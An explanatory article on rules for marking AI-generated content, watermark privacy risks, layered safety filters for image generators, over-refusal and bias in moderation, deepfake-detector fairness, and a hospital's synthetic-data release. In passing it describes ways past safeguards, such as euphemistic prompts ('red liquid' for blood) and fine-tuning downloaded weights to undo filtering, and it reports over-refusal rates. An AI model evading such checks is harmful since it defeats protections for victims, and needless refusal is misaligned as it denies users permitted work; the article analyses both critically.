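| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers | Machine-readable marks on generated images, video, audio and text, and a way to detect them | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
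| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Clear labels on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Generative AI companies | Data in images, video and audio showing that AI made them, which system, and when | Early August 2026 |

Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) traces the EU's grace period to an amending law called the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the grace period applied only to the marking duty, and only to systems on the market before 2 August. It has now ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

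Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out ways to meet these requirements. Providers that sign the code commit to marking their output, offering a detection tool, and testing both the marks and the tool before a system goes on sale (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

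The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged it adequate, so signatories can use it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and may get more requests for information. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deepfake" to include realistic people who don't exist but plausibly could. An advertiser who uses a generated picture of a doctor may therefore have to label it if viewers would take it for a real photograph. Under the guidelines, the provider's system must also mark changes such as altering a person's skin colour or replacing one person in a photograph with another.

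Private individuals don't have to label deepfakes that they make for purely personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. The provider must still mark the output. The guidelines encourage social media platforms to keep these marks, but Article 50 doesn't require a platform to do so if it only distributes other people's content. (A mark also has no bearing on whether the content is illegal.)

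California's law covers less content but places a duty on platforms. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) mentions images, video and audio in its account of the law, but not text. From 1 January 2027, large social media platforms must give users a way to see the embedded data. Requirements for phones and cameras follow in 2028, so that genuine photographs can also have a record of their origin.

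### Does the law cover unpublished training data?

Suppose the hospital generates its 600 records with its own model, uses them to train a classifier and never publishes them. None of the exclusions in the Commission's guidelines mentions synthetic training data by name, but several probably apply:

- The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions.
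- It also excludes systems and output that serve only scientific research.
- The marking duty doesn't cover output that passes only between machines and that no person sees.
- It doesn't cover intermediate material in closed product development, although it does cover the final output.

Unpublished synthetic training data is probably exempt, and the purpose of Article 50(2) also supports this reading. The article aims to stop people from mistaking generated content for something else, and a classifier can't be deceived in that sense. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

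Apart from the research exclusion, the guidelines exempt some business uses, but only if the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals within the organisations involved can see it, and nobody intends to share it outside. A hospital that publishes its synthetic X-rays or sells them to another company couldn't rely on this exemption. It might still be able to use the research exclusion if the images were used only for research.

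Published tables are harder to classify. The guidelines define text to include sequences of numbers that people can read and interpret, but they exempt short sequences without specifying a maximum length.

The hospital's position also depends on where the generator comes from. A company that sells a general image generator normally has to mark its output, whatever the customer uses it for. Someone who builds a training set with such a generator will therefore probably have watermarked images, even if the law doesn't require marks on training data. They then have to consider whether a classifier could detect the watermarks.

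### Could content credentials expose people?

WITNESS, a human rights group, supports transparency rules for AI but warns that content credentials can help governments and others identify the people who use them. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among those most at risk. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines this danger in seven scenarios of misuse, and about thirty experts reviewed it, according to the group's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026).

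In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), technology policy writer Mike Masnick quotes a scenario in which a filmmaker installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name and email address during setup, and the software attaches them to every file she exports by default. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file contains her name.

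WITNESS also worries that governments could pass laws requiring journalists to register their identity with a national authority before their work can have a verified credential. C2PA's standard would need no changes to support this. Viewers face a risk too, because checking a credential can leave a record of what they viewed.

Several features of the current system limit these risks. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, which can be added through an optional extension. A human rights organisation can remove details about the person who filmed a video and still have a credential that software can verify. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. In one example, a photographer wants to show that a picture comes from a particular news agency without the agency being able to tell which of its photographers took it.

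The Commission's guidelines advise against processing information about the creator in order to mark or detect AI content. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor its credentials identify the user. The filmmaker's problem in Masnick's article comes from signed data attached to the file, although the headline refers to watermarks. A text watermark like Claude's cannot store her name.

These replies show that marking doesn't have to reveal who made something. They don't fully answer WITNESS, because the filmmaker could have removed her name if she had known it was there. The problem in her case was the default setting, which the software company chooses. The EU's advice wouldn't clearly help her either, since it concerns marks on AI content and her footage was real. Software that left identity out by default and showed users what a file contained before they exported it would prevent this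 accident, but it wouldn't stop a government from making identification compulsory.

### Does marking stigmatise people who write with AI?

Masnick also objects on behalf of people who use AI legitimately. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), he argues that a watermark reduces many kinds of AI use to a yes-or-no answer, so people hostile to any use of AI could treat a match as proof of cheating. He is particularly concerned about people who write in English as a second language and some disabled people, who may rely on these tools more than others.

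The way text watermarks work partly supports this concern. Suppose two students have the same ideas and write essays of the same length. One writes in her native language and asks Claude to fix the punctuation, so nearly every word is her own and the watermark probably won't register. The other writes in Spanish and asks Claude for an English translation, which is watermarked throughout because Claude chooses every word. A detector would flag only the second essay, although both students did their own thinking.

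Masnick is right that Anthropic marks more than the law requires. The Commission's guidelines treat AI translation as standard editing, which is exempt from marking. They also exempt assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into speech or text without changing its meaning. Anthropic watermarks translations anyway because it applies the watermark to everything its supported models write. It does so worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to particular regions.

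Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a company press release that could carry an AI watermark even though staff wrote it and Claude only translated it or tidied it up. Anthropic's later explanation suggests that a watermark is likely after translation but less likely after light proofreading.

Defenders of marking can point out that a watermark is not a public label. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, stresses that laws generally don't require people to disclose every use of AI. For text, the EU requires a label only if the text is published and informs the public about matters of public interest, and not if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A student's essay or a job application would not normally need a label.

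Restricting access to the detector also limits who can use it to make accusations. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for approved groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations. But an accusation could do some of the most harm in a school or university, and Anthropic plans to expand access.

Software that looks for typical AI phrasing can mistake a person's natural style for a machine's, so its errors may fall more heavily on some groups of writers. Watermarks have an advantage here because their false alarms come from chance agreement with a secret key, which should be equally rare for everyone. With watermarks, unequal treatment is more likely to come from correctly detecting AI text, because people who need help with the language let the model choose more of their words.

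Masnick also argues that the fear behind the EU's rules was exaggerated, since deepfakes have rarely fooled the public. The Grok images show that deepfakes can do great harm even when every viewer knows they are fake, and a mark does little for someone humiliated by a fake nude. Marks are more useful against invented people and fabricated events, where the harm depends on viewers believing what they see.

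A school could avoid much of the unfairness by deciding in advance which uses of AI it allows, and by treating a match as a reason to ask how the student used it. For files, C2PA's optional field for human oversight could record some of how AI was used. A text watermark has no such field, so the student would have to supply drafts or the original Spanish version.

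## What limits misuse at release and in use, and whom do the limits burden?

A developer can remove harmful pictures before training, choose how to release the model, and check what people ask of it. After harm occurs, the law can force platforms to take pictures down. All of these safeguards make mistakes, which can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. In 2022, for example, OpenAI found that a filter meant to make its image generator DALL·E 2 safer also made it more biased.

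### The DALL·E 2 filter

To remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images before training, OpenAI built a classifier for each category from a few hundred examples, then had people label the images that were hardest to classify. It set the thresholds to catch as much harmful material as possible, reasoning that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules.

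To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model's images showed mostly men, and the filtered model's showed almost exclusively men. OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

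The filters used only the images, so the captions gave a separate measure of the damage. Filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, the share of "woman" in their combined mentions would have fallen from 50% to 47.8%, a much smaller shift than the one in the CEO pictures. Keyword counts are only a proxy, because they don't show which pictures of women were removed, and many captions for pictures of women don't contain the word.

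OpenAI corrected the skew by reweighting, which it explained with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes 75 dog photos and 50 cat photos. A generator trained on the remaining photos would draw twice as many cats as dogs. Counting each dog photo twice in training restores the balance.

For real data, OpenAI used the same kind of weights as Choi and colleagues, taken from a classifier that distinguished filtered images from unfiltered ones. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered photos and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so a classifier that recognises only the species gives each dog a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5. Each cat gets (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75, so a dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

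The classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would identify exactly which photos the filter removes, so every surviving photo, dog or cat, would get the same weight and the reweighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore deliberately used a simple classifier that could detect broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

After reweighting, one of the two words was 1% rarer than in the unfiltered data and the other 1% more common, so the gap shrank from 8 points to 2. On the prompts that had shown the problem, the fine-tuned model's pictures were also much closer to the unfiltered model's, though OpenAI gave no figures for this. Reweighting aimed to match the original dataset, in which CEOs were already mostly men. It also couldn't restore the variety in the deleted pictures of women.

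When OpenAI loosened these filters for DALL·E 3, it added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual and hateful imagery. OpenAI then had to rely more on the safeguards around the finished model.

### Weights, hosted access or a dataset

Those later safeguards work only if the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Someone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the safeguards.

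| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Run, change and audit the model in private | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |
| Hosted access | Send requests that the developer permits | Check requests and outputs, change the rules, suspend accounts |
| Only a synthetic dataset | Use a fixed set of samples, or train a new generator on them | Correct later versions, but not recall copies |

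Data filtering is the only safeguard here that remains in a model's weights after someone downloads them, but abusers can weaken it. OpenAI's reasoning that adding knowledge to a model is easier than removing it also applies to them, since they can fine-tune the model on the kind of pictures the developer filtered out.

Hosted access burdens honest users. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and researchers need to look inside a model to find out why it treats groups differently. Releasing only a dataset avoids some of these problems and lets the developer inspect every item first. But recipients can't request cases that the dataset lacks, so a group the developer overlooked stays missing.

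### Checking prompts and pictures

OpenAI checks hosted image generation in several layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a request to Images 2.5 passes through these steps:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it outright.
2. A second model, trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the text and any uploaded pictures.
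3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The second model checks the result before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how well two layers of checks catch violations. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts written to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The image check caught 87.3% of these, the prompt check caught 77.2%, and together they caught 96.1%. If the two checks made mistakes independently, they would have missed about 20 images. They missed 27, so violations missed by one check were more likely to be missed by the other.

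In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before generating an image, 6.7% of images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. But the checks missed 12.5% of the violations in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode, so violations got through in just under 1% of all attempts in both modes. When a model breaks the rules less often, the remaining violations can evidently be harder for the filters to catch.

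On a separate set of adversarial prompts, the two versions of Images 2.5 showed users an unsafe picture 1.09% and 1.41% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Both the prompt and the picture need checking because either check can miss harmful content. People can get past a prompt check by using harmless words for harmful things, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI found that an early picture classifier for DALL·E 3 caught only 1.6% of a set of 64 difficult pictures, many of which were offensive in just one small area. The company then made training examples by pasting a piece of a sexual picture over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless pieces into other pictures so that the classifier wouldn't treat every pasted patch as offensive. With cleaner training data, better tuning and a check of three parts of each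 picture, detection rose to 78.1%.

OpenAI says that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, The Next Web reported, so even small error rates matter. If one request in a thousand were malicious and 1% of those succeeded, about 30,000 harmful images would get through every week. If the filters also wrongly blocked 1% of about 3 billion harmless requests, they would refuse about 30 million a week. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 include measurements of how often harmful images get through, but they give no rate for wrongful refusals, either overall or by group.

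### Real people's likenesses

A nudity filter won't stop a generated picture of a politician taking a bribe. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures among more than 100,000 requests, and the model sometimes drew public figures when the prompt didn't name them. OpenAI responded by blocking more names, having ChatGPT refuse such requests, and adding a classifier to detect famous faces in the finished pictures.

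OpenAI later relaxed this approach. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allowed people to make pictures of adult public figures within the general content rules, and let public figures opt out. An opt-out is of little use to a schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photograph, because she is not on any list of names and a face classifier would not be expected to recognise her. Her protection depends on checks of the uploaded photograph and the requested edit, which Images 2.5 now analyses together.

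Checks on individual requests can also miss a user who tries many slight variations. For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for biological misuse in past conversations, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of it. It has also expanded its monitoring more generally, with several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors. Such monitoring reduces users' privacy, because people or automated systems must store and read their requests.

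### Bans and removal

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures made with Grok.

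UK law goes further and applies earlier. Since 6 February 2026, creating or even requesting an AI-generated intimate image of someone without their consent has been an offence, even if the tool doesn't produce it, according to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April and took effect two months later, according to Kingsley Napley (2026). It criminalises creating or distributing "nudification" tools, which Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes as AI tools designed to generate fake intimate images.

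The same Act sets a 48-hour deadline for platforms. They must also stop people from uploading the image again (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026), and individuals who fail to comply can face criminal liability (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026).

EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to ban nudification apps, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported. Parliament and the Council planned to adopt the ban formally before 2 August.

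A ban on tools designed for abuse is easiest to apply to an app advertised only for that purpose. Grok was a general chatbot, so its makers could say they designed it for other things. The UK's offence of requesting an image fills part of this gap because it applies to users of any tool.

Fast removal can also take down lawful pictures. The US Act protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, so an unsure platform has good reason to delete. Someone could exploit this by reporting a sex educator's or a queer artist's own pictures. The Act gives the person who posted them no right to a hearing or an appeal.

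### Who gets refused?

Models that block more harmful requests also tend to block more harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on 1,785 harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as one about destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The rank correlation between safety and needless refusal was 0.898. Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights anyone can download, refused almost nothing.

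The refusals seem to come largely from the layers around a model. DALL·E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy when Cheng and colleagues used it through ChatGPT, but only 7.5% when they used it through OpenAI's developer interface. The researchers kept only prompts that another model often refused, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

Some of the newer evidence concerns prompts that name groups. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of short scene descriptions, including 44.0% of those in the race category and 29.9% of those in the religion category. One refused prompt was "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook." OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of the same requests, so a public service can operate without a high refusal rate. But the prompts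 came from collections of stereotypes, and some are unusual requests for an image. The study also didn't compare otherwise identical prompts about different groups.

Refusal rates also differ across countries and languages. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan and 52% for Ukraine, but under 17% for English-speaking countries. Language and country varied together in the prompts, so either could explain the difference. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused less often, mainly on policing, immigration and politics.

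*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to transform photographs of people to fit various identities, and GPT refused at different rates for identities that included "gay" and those that included "straight". Refusing can be sensible, since the request invites a model to draw a stereotype onto someone's face, but that reason applies equally to both words.

Raw refusal rates can differ between groups even when a model treats the groups the same, because the test prompts about one group may be toxic more often. Suppose a model refuses 80% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If half the test prompts about group A are toxic and a fifth of those about group B are, the model will refuse 42.5% of A's prompts and 20% of B's. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusted for this in language models, and the remaining gaps were small, up to 1.16% for Llama-3-8B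 and 2.16% for Teuken. It still found cases in which identity words alone triggered a refusal.

Relying on such words makes filters block harmless text and miss hateful text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial text-moderation services and found that they tended to block harmless mentions of Black people, Jews, gay people and Muslims, including replies to hate speech. They also missed messages that used coded language to express hate toward LGBTQ and disabled people. A filter can therefore block a group's own speech and still fail to protect that group from hate.

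Refusals can also protect some groups less than others. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, found signs that Meta's image generator refused sexualised requests about Black girls less often than the same requests about White or Asian girls, but the difference was not statistically significant, with as few as 15 attempts per prompt. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 2% and 4% would take about 1,100 prompts per group.

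Filters for sexual images also require someone to decide which bodies and clothes count as sexual. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, especially pictures of women. If the system only blocked these pictures, people who asked for ordinary pictures of women would be refused more often. OpenAI instead had the model try again while steering it away from sexual content, which reduced suggestive pictures to 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen to provoke them.

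Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) worried that moderation treats queer bodies as sexual by default and gives creators no way to contest a removal. Only four people examined that scenario, so their concerns identify a problem to measure but don't show how large it is. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), based on work with queer artists, proposes basing moderation on whether the people involved consented instead of enforcing one idea of what is "safe". Consent distinguishes a self-portrait from a fake nude better than the amount of visible skin does, but software can't detect it from the image. A service would have to verify who is in an uploaded photograph, which creates its own privacy risk.

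Cheng and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the prompt often changed its meaning, so this is not a reliable fix either. A more promising first step is for developers to test pairs of prompts that differ only in the group named, publish the filter's false positives and false negatives for each group, and tell users why a prompt was blocked and let them appeal.

### Detectors that mistake real faces for fakes

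When a picture has no watermark or credential, a platform may use a deepfake detector, a classifier that estimates whether the picture is fake. A false alarm can lead a platform to remove a genuine video or make a real person fail an online identity check.

*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 329,309 faces, divided by sex and three skin tones. One widely used detector, EfficientNet-B4, wrongly flagged up to 33.0% of real faces in a dark-skinned group as fake, compared with about 9% in the group where it did best. Light-skinned men were the smallest group in the training data, so group size alone can't explain the pattern. The researchers suspect that detectors treat skin texture as a sign of forgery.

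Their remedy first sorts the demographic groups into sets on which the detector's errors differ most. It then trains the detector with a penalty for each set $k$:

$$\left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, L_k(w \cdot f) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

Here $f$ is the detector's output and $L_k$ its loss on set $k$. The penalty is zero only if multiplying the output by some number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would not improve predictions for that set. This pushes the detector toward features whose meaning doesn't change with the group. The method also samples the groups equally and penalises differences in false alarms. A smaller experiment tested these parts separately:

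| Training | Real faces wrongly flagged | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 17.2 points |
| Equal sampling of groups | 12.7% | 14.3 points |
| Equal sampling and false-alarm penalty | 100% | Not meaningful |
| Full method | 9.2% | 6.5 points |

The gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in false alarms and the other in detected fakes. Equal sampling alone did little, as expected if the features are the problem. Adding the false-alarm penalty made the detector label every face fake, so it treated all groups equally but could not tell real faces from fake ones. With full training, the complete method kept false alarms below 3.4% in every group and caught more than 97% of fakes. On four separate collections the gaps were wider, from 5.6 to 24.1 points, even though the training data came from the same four sources.

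Other studies find smaller differences. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) reports 81.6% accuracy for African American faces and 87% to 89% for the other racial groups, with almost no difference between the sexes. In *BabelFake* (2026), most gaps by sex and ethnicity were below 4 AUC points, and the largest was 6.4.

However, a detector can have the same AUC for two groups and still have different false-alarm rates. If every real face in one group scores 0.6 and every fake scores 0.9, that group's AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every real face. Detector buyers should therefore ask for each group's false-alarm rate at the threshold they will use.

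*Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) corrects the scores of an existing detector without retraining it. A small added network takes the detector's score and a numerical summary of the face, and learns for which kinds of face the score is too high or too low. Training this network requires examples labelled real or fake, but no labels for sex or race. On one standard detector, accuracy for the worst-off of 14 groups rose from 92.9% to 94.1%, but the gap in false alarm rates between groups widened from 5.3 to 6.3 percentage points.

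The correction raised overall accuracy from 41% to 64% on a type of fake absent from the detector's training data, but raised worst-group accuracy only from 31% to 42%. These accuracies are too low to justify removing a video or rejecting an identity document based on the detector alone.

### Should the hospital release its generator?

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples has trained a generator on its 1,000 chest X-ray records and used it to add 360 sick and 240 healthy synthetic patients to group B. Other hospitals want to use the results. The main danger is to the patients the generator learned from, especially the 40 sick patients in B.

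The privacy test can follow the one OpenAI used for DALL·E 2. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 training captions, ranked them by similarity to the original pictures and inspected the closest matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, all of pictures with many near-duplicates in the training data. After removing near-duplicates, OpenAI repeated the test and found no copies.

The hospital should run this test separately for each group-label cell. Say it generates 10,000 X-rays per cell and radiologists find 20 copies, all of sick patients in group B. The copy rate is 0.05% across all four cells but 0.2% in that one. If the hospital published 360 images from that cell without checking them, the chance of exposing at least one patient would be about 51%.

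The balancing itself may be the cause. To improve the generator's handling of rare cases, the hospital may have trained it on each of the 40 patients ten times as often as on each patient in A, which has much the same effect as duplicating their data. The hospital could repeat those patients less often, remove repeat scans of the same person, or start from a generator trained elsewhere, and then test again.

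Finding zero copies in 10,000 images shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At that upper limit, 360 published images would contain an expected 0.1 copies, and radiologists can check every image. A hosted generator that produced 100,000 images of the same cell would produce an expected 30 copies at the same limit. If the weights were released, people could generate any number of images without anyone checking them.

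On these figures, the hospital should release the 600 synthetic X-rays and keep the generator private. Hosted access would make sense later, if researchers need cases that the dataset lacks and the hospital can compare each output with the training scans before sending it. The hospital should release the weights only if it would be willing to publish the training scans, because it can't rule out that someone will extract the scans from the weights.

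Recipients should agree not to try to identify patients or pass the data on. They should also agree not to use a classifier trained on the data for care until they have tested the classifier on real patients from each group. The hospital should set a deadline for answering applications, give reasons for refusals and charge no fee. Otherwise the terms will mostly exclude small clinics, which may treat the patients the dataset was meant to help.

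Each X-ray needs a flag in a separate file showing whether it is synthetic, and the dataset needs the kind of record described earlier. The hospital should add each cell's privacy test results and a warning that the 50% disease rate in group B is artificial.

The hospital should keep a list of recipients so that it can ask them to delete an image if someone later recognises a patient. If it offers hosted access, it shouldn't cap requests for rare groups, since that would burden the people who study them. Checking each output for copying is fairer, but it can skew the data, as OpenAI's filter did. If the check discards 36 of the 360 synthetic sick patients and 2 of the 240 synthetic healthy ones, the disease rate in group B falls from 50% to 47.8%, so the hospital has to recount the cells after filtering and test any replacements it generates.
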